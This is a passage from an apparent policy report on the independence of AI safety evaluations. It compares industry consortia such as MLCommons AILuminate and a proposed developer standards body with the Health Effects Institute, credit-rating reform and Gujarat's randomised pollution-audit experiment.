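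The report says assessors should have independent judgement, suitable access and clear methods. Its main requirements for an effective assessment are rigour, expertise, access and security, and they don't include a right to publish. It also calls for "sustainable funding models" without proposing one. The report doesn't claim to set a standard, but its description of what member companies do or have considered shows how little they had agreed to give up by 2025.

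### MLCommons and its safety grades

MLCommons, an engineering consortium that builds benchmarks for the AI industry, has a much broader membership of more than 125 technology companies, academics and other researchers. Google Research's *Supporting benchmarks for AI safety with MLCommons* (2023) argued that safety benchmarks should be a collective effort, and MLCommons later produced one called AILuminate.

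AILuminate tests how often a chatbot gives harmful answers. MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* describes 12 categories of hazard, with 1,000 secret prompts for each in the official test and another 12,000 public prompts for practice. Software judges the answers, and most grades depend on how the chatbot's number of harmful answers compares with that of a reference system, drawn from the safest openly available models with fewer than 15 billion parameters. If the reference system gives harmful answers to 2% of the 12,000 official prompts, or 240, a chatbot with between 120 and 360 harmful answers gets "Good", and one with more than 720 gets "Poor". Only "Excellent" has a fixed standard, which is fewer than 0.1% harmful answers, or fewer than 12 here.

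A company with billions to spend can therefore get a "Good" rating for a chatbot that gives almost 50% more bad answers than a small free model. The test also covers only single questions, so it can't detect whether a chatbot gives in to a user who persists for an hour. A chatbot that refused every request would score very well. MLCommons acknowledges the last two limits. These limits don't show that members wanted a mild test, since long conversations are harder to score consistently, but a consortium of developers would have little reason to make the test harder quickly.

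#### Fees and votes

Members fund MLCommons, and companies pay according to the size of their staff. A company with 500 or more employees pays $90,000 to join and another $90,000 a year, while one with 10 to 499 employees pays $18,000 for each, according to MLCommons' *Get Involved*. The same page lists an increase from June 2025, so the current fees may be higher. Losing one member's fee is unlikely to close a benchmark. MLCommons also has sponsors, and the fees don't show how much it depends on them.

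Companies of both sizes can vote, as can academics, who join free. Nonprofits and government bodies can join only as non-voting observers, although those with ten or more employees pay the same fees as companies. A consumer group with 20 staff would pay $18,000 a year, the same as a chatbot company of that size, but only the company could vote. The academics may partly balance the companies, depending on how many join. Companies also have people on the board, including James Goel, who leads work on AI standards at the chipmaker Qualcomm.

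The working group behind AILuminate is more open, since anyone can join it without becoming a member of MLCommons. Academics, industry experts and people from civil society helped develop the benchmark. They set the rules for what counts as a harmful answer, and several outside suppliers provided the prompts, according to MLCommons' *Robust Assessment Standard*. This makes it hard for one developer to slip in questions that suit its own model.

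MLCommons also keeps its official prompts and scoring software secret. A developer gets its grades but can't see which questions its model failed. By contrast, OpenAI owned the FrontierMath questions and had most of the solutions.

#### Keeping a poor grade private

For the launch, MLCommons chose the developers of greatest public interest and worked with each one to pick two models, one advanced and one cheaper or more accessible. It also offered to include sponsors in the results. A sponsor that expected a poor grade could presumably decline, though MLCommons might still have chosen it for its prominence.

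Developers can practise before they take the official test. The online practice test uses the same secret scoring software and about half of the full set of prompts. If that means 6,000 prompts and a chatbot gives bad answers to 2% of them, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.02 \times 0.98}{6000}} \approx 0.0018$$

or about 0.18 percentage points. With the reference system also at 2%, a chatbot would have to reach 3% to drop from "Good" to "Fair", more than five standard errors away. The developer would know its grade almost for certain before asking for the official one. If the practice grade is "Poor", it can fix the chatbot and try again, or never take the official test at all.

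Letting developers practise makes chatbots safer if the developers use the results to fix problems. But MLCommons' *AILuminate Messaging Guidelines* prohibit anyone from publishing unofficial results, including practice results. The rule sensibly stops a company from running an easy part of the test and advertising the score, but it would also stop a university researcher from reporting that a popular chatbot had failed the practice test. A small demonstration set has an open licence, so the researcher might be able to publish a result from it without using the AILuminate name, but the guidelines make no exception for that set.

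The guidelines also forbid comparing AILuminate results with those of other benchmarks. Taken literally, this rule would prevent a reviewer from pointing out that a chatbot MLCommons graded "Very Good" did badly on another test.

MLCommons is less clear about whether poor grades on the official test are published. It promises public results for all the systems it tests, but it also says that official results "can be published", which sounds optional. It could remove the doubt by requiring developers to agree to publication before they see the grade.

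MLCommons has also been developing a test of how much a chatbot's safety falls when users try to get round its safeguards. The draft version covers open-weight models but doesn't name them, following MLCommons' policy for unfinished benchmarks. Withholding the names is fair to developers while the test may still contain mistakes, but it means buyers can't use the results to choose a safer model.

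### A standards authority for frontier developers

Neither of these consortia tests the most advanced models before release. In 2023, Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues proposed an international consortium that might, with both developers and third-party evaluators as members. They hoped it would coordinate a field with too few evaluators and bad incentives.

The developers' current plan is closer to a trade body. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for an American organisation to test the most powerful systems before release. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which US brokerage firms regulate themselves. He wanted industry to provide most of the money, to pay for skilled staff and computing power, according to CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body*. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic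 and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working on a standards body with Anthropic and Google.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had first wanted federal oversight, but a draft White House order failed to win enough support within the administration. They then decided to go ahead without the government and hoped to launch their own body by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the body, whose name is tentative, would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting accidents, and would certify outside auditors. Nobody has explained how it would enforce any of this.

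It also isn't settled whether the authority would run tests itself or who could join. 李 reports in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* that some in the working group think CAISI lacks the resources for all the tests they want. Meta and many open-source developers were not expected to be in the first round of assessments. The candidates for scientific adviser included Elizabeth Barnes of METR, though the group hadn't yet approached everyone on its list. If she took the job while still running METR, she would advise a body that might certify METR as an auditor.

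Such a body could do things that the AI Safety Fund and MLCommons don't. Its members have the unreleased models, and their engineers know where earlier tests went wrong. They could tell each other about a dangerous weakness before anyone publishes it, and share the cost of a test that each would otherwise build alone. An outside evaluator could perhaps agree on one set of access terms with all of them, which would save months of negotiation.

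Smaller companies worry about what else the members might agree on. Aidan Gomez, the head of the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the big American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. If the authority required every model to pass a test costing $5 million, Google could easily afford it, but a company with revenue of $20 million would spend a quarter of that on testing a single model. The founders could reduce the problem by charging according to revenue and giving smaller companies a say in the standards.

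Antitrust law limits what competitors can do together. A shared test is fairly easy to defend, but an agreement to hold back products until everyone has passed it might look like collusion. MLCommons reports its membership to the US government under a 1993 law on cooperative research. According to a 2025 notice in the Federal Register, it did so to limit antitrust plaintiffs to their actual damages in specified circumstances. US plaintiffs can normally recover three times their losses, so a rival that proved a $10 million loss might get $10 million instead of $30 million. Collusion is still illegal under the 1993 law.

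Anthropic's Dario Amodei has asked for a narrow waiver so that developers can coordinate on safety. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, said he was "deeply suspicious" of companies that want exemptions while lobbying for new rules, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026). A waiver that covered shared tests and accident reports, but not prices or release dates, would address part of his objection. The government could also send an observer to the developers' meetings.

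FINRA is a poor precedent for a body that developers can leave, because US brokerage firms that deal with the public generally have to belong to it. A federal regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission, also oversees it. A developer that expected to fail the authority's test could resign before the result came out and keep selling its model. The founders could at least agree that the authority will finish and publish any test under way when a member resigns.

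## The Health Effects Institute: research paid for half by government and half by carmakers

Since 1980, carmakers and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which regulates them, have jointly funded the Health Effects Institute (HEI), a Boston nonprofit that pays for research on how air pollution affects people's health. HEI's revenue is about $13 million a year. Carmakers and EPA have different interests, and neither picks the studies. In a consortium made up only of AI companies, by contrast, the members can agree to drop a test that embarrasses them all. HEI kept its funders after a bitter dispute over fine particles in the late 1990s, but EPA has recently cut its contribution.

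### Why EPA and the carmakers set it up

In 1977 Congress required vehicle companies to test the health effects of their emissions. The companies and EPA were on poor terms, and each produced studies to defend its own position. Greenbaum (2022), in the talk *Gaining Sponsor Support, While Maintaining Scientific Independence*, calls this "dueling, defensive science". He was HEI's president then, so this is the institute's own account. In 1978 and 1979 EPA's administrator and the heads of the car companies looked for a way to produce results both sides would trust, and they launched HEI in 1980.

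EPA might not have believed a study paid for by a carmaker alone, even a good one. Carmakers had the same doubts about EPA's work. Paying together gave each side research that the other would find harder to dismiss. Both therefore had a self-interested reason to keep paying, but only as long as each cared what the other believed.

### How HEI chooses and judges a study

HEI gets half of its core funds from the EPA and half from the motor vehicle industry, according to *Health Effects Institute (United States)* (Heierbacher, 2010). The industry's half now comes from 19 vehicle and engine makers, including Ford, Toyota and Cummins. HEI's accounts give a single total for industry, so outsiders can't tell whether one company pays most of it.

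EPA's administrator and the main industry sponsors have to agree on the members of HEI's board. The board then appoints two committees of scientists without asking the sponsors. HigherGov, a website that republishes federal award records, carries EPA's description of what happens next:

1. HEI writes a research plan every five years, after consulting EPA, the companies and others.
2. About once a year it invites proposals on a topic from the plan. It expects each call to lead to four to eight studies.
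3. Outside experts score the proposals, and the Research Committee chooses among them. The board reviews how the committee made its choice and gives final approval.
4. The researchers do the work and write a report on it.
5. The Review Committee has experts examine the report, and writes a commentary on its strengths and weaknesses.

HEI publishes the report and the commentary together, whether or not the researchers found any harm. Greenbaum adds that researchers can also publish in journals, but they must give HEI a full account of every analysis they ran, so they can't report only the most striking one.

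Having one committee choose studies and another review them protects against bias. Suppose the Research Committee spends $800,000 on a study of diesel exhaust and asthma. The team reports a link, but it had only one pollution monitor in each city. The Research Committee may not want to admit that it backed a weak design. The Review Committee didn't choose the study, so it can say in print that the evidence is weak. A carmaker that wanted to influence the result would have to win over one committee to get the researchers it wanted and the other to get a favorable review, and it appoints neither.

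The sponsors have some influence through the board. Both must approve its members, so HEI will probably get people neither side strongly dislikes, which could exclude some well-informed critics of either.

HEI also refuses to say what the government should do about its findings. According to Greenbaum, the board worried that if HEI took a position, people would read its later results as an attempt to justify that position.

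### The reanalysis of the fine particle studies

In the 1990s, the Harvard Six Cities study of 8,111 adults and an American Cancer Society study of 552,138 adults linked early death to fine particles, which are small enough to enter the lungs and bloodstream. After adjusting for smoking, body mass and other personal risks, the Six Cities researchers found that people in the most polluted cities died at 1.26 times the rate of people in the least polluted (95% confidence interval 1.08 to 1.47), according to *Particulate Matter Air Pollution*.

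EPA relied on both studies when it set limits on fine particles in 1997. Industry groups and members of Congress questioned the reliability of the results, and many wanted to see the raw data. But the data included personal health information that the researchers had promised to keep confidential. EPA, industry and Congress called for an independent reanalysis. Harvard and the Cancer Society agreed to open their data to a team that HEI would choose, which let outsiders check the results without making the participants' records public.

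The team, led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa, compared a sample of the original questionnaires and death certificates with the data files, then repeated the main calculations. For the Six Cities study, it found that the death rate was 28% higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted one. The original researchers had found 26%. For the Cancer Society study, it found 18%, compared with 17% originally.

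The calculations assume that each extra microgram of particles per cubic metre of air multiplies the death rate by the same amount. The most and least polluted of the six cities were 18.6 micrograms apart, so the increase for every 10 micrograms was

$$1.28^{10/18.6} - 1 \approx 0.14$$

or about 14%. This fits the range of 13% to 16% that *Particulate Matter Exposures, Mortality, and Cardiovascular Disease* gives for the original study and its later follow-up.

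Repeating a calculation won't reveal a flaw in the original method. Polluted cities might have had more deaths because they were poorer, for example. So the team also tested other explanations, using the larger Cancer Society study. They combined information about each person with information about each metropolitan area, such as income, poverty and unemployment. *Non-Chemical Stressors and Cumulative Risk Assessment* reports that the link between particles and deaths remained after the team accounted for these local conditions. But the link was stronger among people with less education, and it weakened when the team took sulphur dioxide, another pollutant, into account.

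A reanalysis can't show that every other group of people would give the same result, and a later study of male health professionals found no link between fine particles and deaths from all causes. But the reanalysis did answer the charge that the 1997 limits rested on bad data or a convenient choice of method.

The result was unwelcome to companies whose engines produce fine particles, but they kept funding HEI. Ford, General Motors, Cummins and Detroit Diesel were sponsors in 2025, and ExxonMobil and the American Petroleum Institute also gave support. That rules out a lasting boycott, though a company could have complained privately or paid less for a year or two without any public record. Business groups that opposed the 1997 limits put much of their effort into fighting them in court.

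The dispute over confidential data returned two decades later, when EPA itself proposed a "transparency" rule that would have given it grounds to discount studies whose underlying data weren't available for others to check. HEI sent the agency a formal response, according to HEI's *New SoGA 2025 Report*. HEI's reanalysis was already an example of outsiders checking such a study without making the data public.

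### Slow studies and shared priorities

HEI takes years to produce an answer. One recent call for proposals offered $2.5 million for studies lasting two to three years, and review follows. A study of how lower pollution affected deaths during the Covid-19 lockdowns of early 2020 came out in March 2025. Another, on Covid-19 and air pollution in California, was still in review at the end of 2025.

HEI consults its sponsors on the plan that determines which subjects it will invite proposals on, so they help set its priorities even though they don't choose studies. A question that neither EPA nor the carmakers want to pay for may never reach the Research Committee. HEI has found other funders for some subjects, but each subject still needs someone willing to fund it. A separate energy programme studies pollution near oil and gas wells, and its sponsors include EPA, ConocoPhillips, Halliburton,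 ExxonMobil and the Hillman Foundation. UNICEF, the World Bank and several foundations support HEI's work abroad.

People who distrust either funder have reasonable objections. An environmental campaigner can point out that carmakers help approve the board of an institute that studies exhaust. An oil executive can object that EPA paid for much of the work of an institute that then vouched for the science behind EPA's own rule. HEI's best answer to both is the published commentary and the outside access to data, which let critics check its studies for bias. Neither would reveal bias in HEI's choice of which studies to commission.

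### EPA's smaller share

The accounts that Health Effects Institute (2025) published show EPA moving money from air pollution research in general to the energy programme.

| Income | Year to June 2024 | Year to June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| EPA grants for air pollution research | $4.3 million | $2.2 million |
| EPA contracts for energy research | $2.4 million | $5.1 million |
| Industry contributions | $5.3 million | $5.3 million |
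| Everything else | $1.0 million | $0.6 million |
| Total | $13.0 million | $13.3 million |

HEI's total income rose slightly, but it can't freely spend money from an energy contract on a study of car exhaust. HEI gave no reason for the fall in grants. Timing might explain some of it, since HEI plans and raises money in five-year cycles and one was ending in 2025.

But EPA's next grant, awarded in September 2025, was only $15 million for the five years to August 2030. EPA had awarded $25 million for 2015 to 2020, according to its *Partnership with the Health Effects Institute* (2019). The new grant provides $3 million a year instead of $5 million, a cut of 40% before inflation. If industry keeps giving $5.3 million a year, EPA will supply a little over a third of their combined contributions to the core programme, or more if some of the industry money is for energy research. Between July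 2025 and February 2026, HEI changed the description of its government and industry funding on its website from "balanced" to "joint".

The new grant comes from EPA's Office of Air and Radiation, which writes the air pollution rules that HEI's studies inform. EPA filed the grant under three of its goals, including restoring "American energy dominance" and protecting American car jobs. This doesn't give EPA a say over any study, but an agency that justifies the money as help for carmakers might press for different subjects in the next five-year plan.

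HEI has coped so far. It cut administrative spending by about a fifth in the year to June 2025, and industry funding held steady. It still spent $2.5 million more than it took in, after a shortfall of $2.2 million the year before. The resulting drop in its funds came entirely from money that donors had earmarked for particular purposes, which makes it less alarming. The unrestricted reserve grew slightly, to $2.1 million, but would cover only about seven weeks of spending. In late November 2026 HEI was hiring, offering research awards and preparing its 2027 conference.

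A funder can also hurt an institute like this by paying late. In June 2024, HEI had done $6.4 million of grant work that it hadn't yet billed for, more than all its unrestricted cash and investments. A year later, it had cleared the whole amount. If a large funder had refused to pay before then, HEI might have had to stop studies already under way.

Pressure on EPA's share of the funding may grow. *Trump aims to cut EPA's budget in half* (Bogardus, Guillén and colleagues, 2026) reports that President Trump proposed cutting the agency's 2027 budget by 52%. The federal record lists HEI's full $15 million as already obligated, which protects it more than a promise of yearly payments would, but an agency can sometimes terminate a grant.

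EPA is also using less of the kind of evidence HEI produces. It plans to stop putting a dollar value on the health benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone, according to HealthDay's *EPA May Stop Assessing Health Benefits When Setting Air Pollution Rules* (2026). Under the previous administration, EPA had estimated that tighter limits on particles could prevent up to 4,500 early deaths in 2032. Officials now say such figures gave the public "false precision". A spokeswoman said the agency still considers health effects. But if the estimates no longer count when EPA compares costs and benefits, a new HEI study will have less effect on the rules, even if EPA paid for it and HEI published it in full.

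So HEI has survived a large cut by one of its two main funders, but it has not faced a complete withdrawal. EPA supplied 56% of its revenue in the year to June 2025, and industry supplied 40%. Losing either would almost certainly force HEI to cut core work, so both are pivotal funders. Having two main funders has done more to protect what HEI can publish than to secure its survival.

### What AI evaluation could borrow

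An evaluation body funded by AI developers and a government could easily copy HEI's two committees. One would commission tests, for example of whether models help with cyberattacks, and the other would publish a critique of each result. The body could also sit outside the government, as HEI does. EPA can reduce HEI's funding, but it doesn't review HEI's studies before they come out. The Trump administration, by contrast, could tell CAISI to stop publishing.

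The fine particle reanalysis is a good model for handling disputes over secret evidence, such as the material that Anthropic redacted from METR's report on its research. A body like HEI could choose a team to check that material. Anthropic would have to agree, and it might have less reason to do so than Harvard had. Harvard's researchers could expect the check to clear their names, while a developer might expect it to confirm bad news about its models.

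HEI's access to what it studies is much harder to copy. HEI is funding a researcher in Nepal to measure rural air with a network of cheap sensors. She doesn't need a carmaker's permission, but an AI evaluator often needs the developer's permission to examine a system. AI findings also go out of date sooner than HEI's. A study of what particles do to the lungs is still useful after carmakers redesign their engines, but a five-year study of a chatbot would describe a product that nobody uses any more. Kalkar and colleagues argue that a finding should apply only to the version of a system that the evaluator examined, and that someone should reassess it after an update.

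AI developers would also have more to lose from a single result than carmakers do. City air contains exhaust from every make of car, so a study linking it to asthma reflects badly on all 19 sponsors and gives customers no reason to switch from Ford to Toyota. An AI evaluation usually names the model, so a poor result could benefit the developer's rivals. The developer that did worst would have a strong reason to dispute the result or stop sponsoring the evaluations.

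HEI's method would therefore suit questions that affect every developer and take years to answer. A joint institute could study whether laboratory tests predict what criminals manage to do with AI, or whether people who rely on chatbots for medical advice end up in worse health. It would be too slow to decide whether a model due out next week is safe to release.

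## Credit ratings and pollution audits: what changes when the client no longer picks and pays the inspector

The Health Effects Institute can spend years on a question about every carmaker's exhaust, but credit rating agencies and factory auditors judge one client at a time, and the client usually chooses and pays them. This client-pays model, called "issuer-pays" in credit rating, gives inspectors a reason to please the people they inspect. After the 2008 financial crisis, the US Senate voted to stop issuers from choosing their rating agency, but the plan never took effect. In an experiment with 473 factories, the Indian state of Gujarat tested a more thorough reform, which cut false reports of compliance with pollution limits by about 80%.

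### Shopping for a credit rating

A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay. Before 2008, banks pooled thousands of mortgages and sold investors claims on the repayments, a form of structured finance. They divided each pool into slices, and the senior slice was paid first, so it lost money only if a large share of the homeowners defaulted. Banks wanted the top rating for as much of each pool as possible, because investors accepted lower interest on top-rated slices and some could buy nothing riskier.

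Suppose a bank shows a $1 billion pool to three agencies, which would give their top ratings to $750 million, $800 million and $850 million of it. The bank hires the most generous agency, and the other two lose the fee. This inflates ratings even if all three agencies are honest. If each estimate has an independent error with a standard deviation of $40 million, the highest of the three will on average be about 0.85 standard deviations, or $34 million, too high. A developer that publishes the best of many test scores benefits from luck in the same way. The agencies that lost the fee also have a reason to be more generous next time, which can push ratings up much further.

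*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) summarises two studies from 2011 that looked for this kind of bias. In one, Griffin and Tang compared two teams inside a single rating agency. One team rated new structured products and had an interest in winning business, while the other monitored products after they were rated. The monitoring team's judgements were more accurate, and the difference between the two teams' judgements predicted later downgrades.

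Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. The gap between the ratings was wider when the issuer-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake. Stricter standards at the investor-paid agency wouldn't explain why the gap grew with the money involved. The study covered ratings of companies, though, and the worst failures of 2008 were in mortgage products.

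The agencies also made mistakes that they could have made whoever paid them. Take a pool of 100 mortgages, each with a 5% chance of default, and a senior slice that loses money if more than 20 default. If homeowners default independently, the chance of a loss is about one in 50 million. Now suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that house prices fall across the country. Each mortgage has a 32% chance of default if prices fall and a 2% chance if they don't, which still averages 5%:

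$$0.1 \times 0.32 + 0.9 \times 0.02 = 0.05$$

The senior slice now loses money almost every time prices fall, so the chance of a loss is about one in ten. The big agencies underestimated how far defaults would move together. An agency that made this mistake could give the slice its top rating in good faith, even if investors were paying for the rating.

Being paid by the banks probably made it harder for agencies to correct such mistakes. An agency that adopted the gloomier assumption would have given banks smaller senior slices than its rivals did, and lost their business. Griffin and Tang's result fits this explanation, because some of the agency's staff were judging the products more accurately. Neither study shows how much of the failure came from who paid and how much from poor models. A different payer would have removed one reason to keep a bad model, but the work of building a better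 one would have remained.

### Why there is no rating board

In May 2010 the Senate passed an amendment, championed by Senator Al Franken, that would have ended the issuer's choice of agency. SEC's *Solicitation of Comment to Assist in Study on Assigned Credit Ratings* (2011), from the Securities and Exchange Commission, reproduces the text. The system would have worked as follows:

1. An issuer asks a new Credit Rating Agency Board for an initial rating and may not approach an agency itself.
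2. The board picks a qualified agency by a published method, such as a lottery or rotation. It can give more work to agencies with better records, but it can't consider which agency the issuer would prefer.
3. The agency accepts or explains its refusal in writing. If it refuses, the board picks another.
4. The issuer pays the agency a reasonable fee.
5. The board reviews each agency's performance at least once a year.

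Investor representatives would have held a majority of the board's seats. Issuers would still have paid for the rating the board arranged, but they would not have chosen the agency. They could have bought extra ratings from agencies they liked, as long as they told the public which rating the board had arranged.

The Dodd-Frank Act, signed that July, replaced the board with section 939F, which gave the SEC 24 months to study the idea. The SEC was then to set up an assignment system, using the Senate's design unless it found a better one. But the section let the SEC act as it "determines is necessary or appropriate" and set no deadline for the new rule.

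The SEC asked the public how to set the fees, whether an assigned rating would look like a government guarantee, and whether the system would be constitutional. Its staff reviewed 32 comment letters, six of them from rating agencies, according to JD Supra. The staff delivered the *Report to Congress on Assigned Credit Ratings* on 18 December 2012, five months late. A note on its cover states that the commissioners had expressed no view on the report's findings.

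According to the law firm Orrick, the staff considered three options: assigning agencies, finding another way to reward accuracy, or changing an existing rule that lets agencies see the same data even if the issuer hasn't hired them. The staff recommended a roundtable on these options, and Chapman and Cutler's *Franken Amendment (Section 939F)* records that the SEC held it in May 2013. The SEC never created the board.

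SFA (2021), a trade association for structured finance, reports that an SEC advisory committee reconsidered assignment in 2019 and 2020 and again didn't recommend it. The committee proposed having issuers and agencies disclose more and letting bondholders ratify the issuer's choice of agency. SFA supported asking issuers to disclose how they choose an agency but considered ratification unworkable for structured products.

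Congress had given the SEC enough discretion to neither create the board nor reject it. Even with the board, a lottery weighted by capacity would mostly have chosen among the three largest agencies, which by the SEC's estimate had issued about 94% of outstanding structured-finance ratings. Guaranteeing an agency a share of the work can also weaken its reason to do it well. The amendment addressed this by letting the board reward past accuracy, but it can take years to learn whether a rating on a pool of 30-year mortgages was right.

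### The Gujarat experiment

Gujarat's audits began with a lawsuit by farmers over industrial waste in an irrigation canal, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019). In 1996 the state's High Court ordered the more polluting plants to have an outside audit every year, because the Gujarat Pollution Control Board had too few staff to inspect them all. An auditor visited a plant for about a day in each of three seasons, measured its pollution and reported to both the plant and the board. The court limited how many plants each team could audit, and the board could strike off an auditor for false reports, but the plant chose and paid the auditor.

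Plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but Duflo and colleagues estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000. The gap suggests that many auditors weren't taking all the measurements. The board didn't trust the reports enough to act on them, and industry went to court to end the audits, arguing that the board ignored the results.

In 2009 the researchers and the board began a two-year experiment with 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile factories. They put 233 plants, chosen at random, under new rules and left 240 under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

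1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. A central pool, which the researchers had raised for the study, paid a fixed 45,000 rupees per audit.
3. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to back-check a random 20% of auditors' readings. They measured the same pollutants at the same places, typically about 10 days after the auditor.
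4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000. The average was still 45,000.

Towards the end, the colleges also back-checked some plants under the old rules, so the researchers could compare the two systems. The table uses the researchers' estimates for all pollutants combined.

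| Plants | Readings within the limit, according to auditors | Readings within the limit, according to back-checks | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old rules | 84.5% | 55.7% | 28.8 points |
| New rules | 66.9% | 61.5% | 5.4 points |

The reform therefore removed about four-fifths of the false reports of compliance:

$$\frac{28.8 - 5.4}{28.8} \approx 0.81$$

Under the old rules, auditors seem to have made up many of their numbers. They reported 73% of airborne particle readings as just below the legal limit (75% to 100% of it), but back-checks put only 19% in that range and 59% above the limit. Under the new rules, auditors still reported 39% of particle readings in that range, compared with 14% in the back-checks.

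Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit when they worked under the new rules. There were nine such firms in the first year and 15 in the second. Because this compares the same firms under each set of rules, the difference can't be explained by better firms signing up for the new system. This is strong evidence that much of the false reporting came from the terms of the work and not from a few dishonest firms.

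About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at the plants again. It was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new rules. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* puts the reduction at 28%. This result is less certain than the one about reporting. Its standard error was 0.10, and capping the highest 1% of readings lowers the estimate to 0.11, although the researchers had good reason to think those readings were genuine. Most of the improvement was in water pollution.

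The dirtiest plants made nearly all the cuts in pollution, so the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. Those plants also had the most to lose from an accurate report. The board threatened to close the plant or cut off its utilities in over 70% of cases when a reading was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases when it was less than one and a half times the limit. Honest audits seem to have changed behaviour mainly where a serious penalty was likely to follow.

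### Which parts of the reform worked

The experiment tested the four changes as a package, because 473 plants were too few to test each one separately. It can't show whether random assignment would have worked without back-checks, or whether a higher fee alone would have helped.

When pay for accuracy began in the second year, the pollution that auditors reported under the new rules rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the earlier trend. The rise may reflect the new pay, but every auditor under the new rules moved to it at once, so something else that changed that year could have contributed. Tentative evidence also suggests that auditors reported more accurately at plants under the old rules after an unexpected back-check there.

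Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts of the reform depend on each other. Without back-checks, an auditor can collect both the higher fee and a bribe. With back-checks alone, the plant can still hire an auditor known for leniency. Random assignment doesn't help much if the fee is too low to pay for the measurements. The economic reasoning is sensible, but the experiment didn't test it.

The blog gulzar05 (2015) objected that the old system was too bad to be a fair comparison, and added that some Indian states already assigned auditors at random to small public works, such as school buildings. The blogger has a point, since nobody should expect an 80% improvement where inspectors are already fairly honest. But the experiment showed how common false reporting was and that some plants polluted less when it fell, and the blogger granted that such evidence helped reformers overcome resistance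 inside the board.

The board's leaders approved the changes in 2012 but had to wait until 2015 for the High Court's permission. Software now assigns the auditors at random, and plants pay a fixed fee. J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution* announced that the new guidelines also required checks on auditors' work. Four years later, 3ie found that officials were reading the reports but nobody was going back to the plants to repeat the measurements. A former official told 3ie that the board had adopted only the "practicable" suggestions. 3ie thought a shortage of money or staff, or the influence of existing auditors, might explain the delay.

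As of 2019, Gujarat was using an untested version of the reform. A plant could no longer replace an auditor for reporting honestly, but without back-checks, an auditor could still invent readings and keep the fee, and the board could not tie pay to accuracy. The states of Odisha and Andhra Pradesh considered the scheme but kept their existing rules. Neither had an established system of outside auditors to build on.

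### Back-checks on AI evaluations

An AI model is easier to check than a factory in one respect. A plant's emissions change from day to day, but a developer can save an exact copy of a model and let a second evaluator repeat the test a month later. The developer has to keep the copy and the settings because, as Kalkar and colleagues point out, a finding about one version may not hold for the next.

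Luck still affects the scores. Suppose an evaluator reports that a model completed 38 of 100 hacking exercises, and a second evaluator repeats the test. If the model has a 38% chance of completing each exercise, the difference between the two scores has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{2 \times \frac{0.38 \times 0.62}{100}} \approx 0.069$$

or about 7 percentage points. A second score of 31 would therefore be weak evidence that the first evaluator had exaggerated. (Real scores would probably vary less, since a model tends to solve some exercises every time and others never.) Twenty such back-checks would reduce the standard error of the average difference to about 1.5 points, enough to expose an evaluator who regularly shaded results by five. But an AI evaluator might need years to complete 20 comparable tests. The Gujarat researchers had more than 1,100 pairs of readings.

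Many AI evaluations produce a judgement instead of a score. When METR found Anthropic's case for very low risk inadequate, there was no measurement for a back-check to repeat. Another reviewer could read the same evidence and honestly disagree. A back-check could still catch a missing document or a conclusion that doesn't follow from the evidence.

A search for weaknesses is easier to check when it succeeds. If an evaluator reports a way round a model's safeguards, a second evaluator can try it. If the first evaluator finds nothing, the second has to do its own search, and may find a weakness that any competent person could have missed. Paying evaluators to agree with a checker, as in Gujarat, would be a mistake for this kind of work, because they would earn more by running the checker's usual tests and leaving out unusual ones that might reveal something new. Pay for accuracy should be limited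 to tests with a clear, repeatable score.

Gujarat's auditors arranged their visits in advance, so a plant could run its pollution-control equipment just for that day. A developer could give evaluators a more cautious model than the one it sells. A back-checker could buy an ordinary account and repeat some of the tests on the public product without asking the developer. Epoch AI did something similar with OpenAI's o3, but its test differed from OpenAI's in too many ways to show what caused the gap in scores. Evaluators therefore need to record exactly which model and settings they used.

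### Assigning evaluators when there are few to choose from

In the first year of the Gujarat experiment, 42 audit firms offered to do more work than the researchers needed. Very few organisations can test an unreleased AI model for biological risks, and conflicts of interest would rule out some of them. A random draw gives the developer its favourite evaluator 5% of the time if 20 are qualified, but half the time if only two are.

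Frequent reassignment would also waste what evaluators have learned about a developer. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs a lot of time to learn about the client, as when auditing a company's accounts. A developer's internal systems also take time to learn, so an assigning body could keep an evaluator at one developer for perhaps three years before moving it to another.

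The small number of frontier developers causes a different problem. An auditor in Gujarat who annoyed one plant could expect random assignments to many others, but an AI evaluator can expect to meet the same few developers repeatedly. It therefore has a reason to stay on good terms with all of them, even if assignments are random. Researchers also couldn't repeat the Gujarat experiment with five developers, because the differences between the companies would hide the effect of the new rules.

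But taking the choice of evaluator away from the developer doesn't require a lottery. The Franken amendment would have let the board consider an agency's expertise and record while ignoring the issuer's wishes. An AI body could do the same even if only three evaluators were qualified. It could also pay them a fixed fee from a central fund, as Tech Policy Press proposes, and that works with any number of evaluators or developers.

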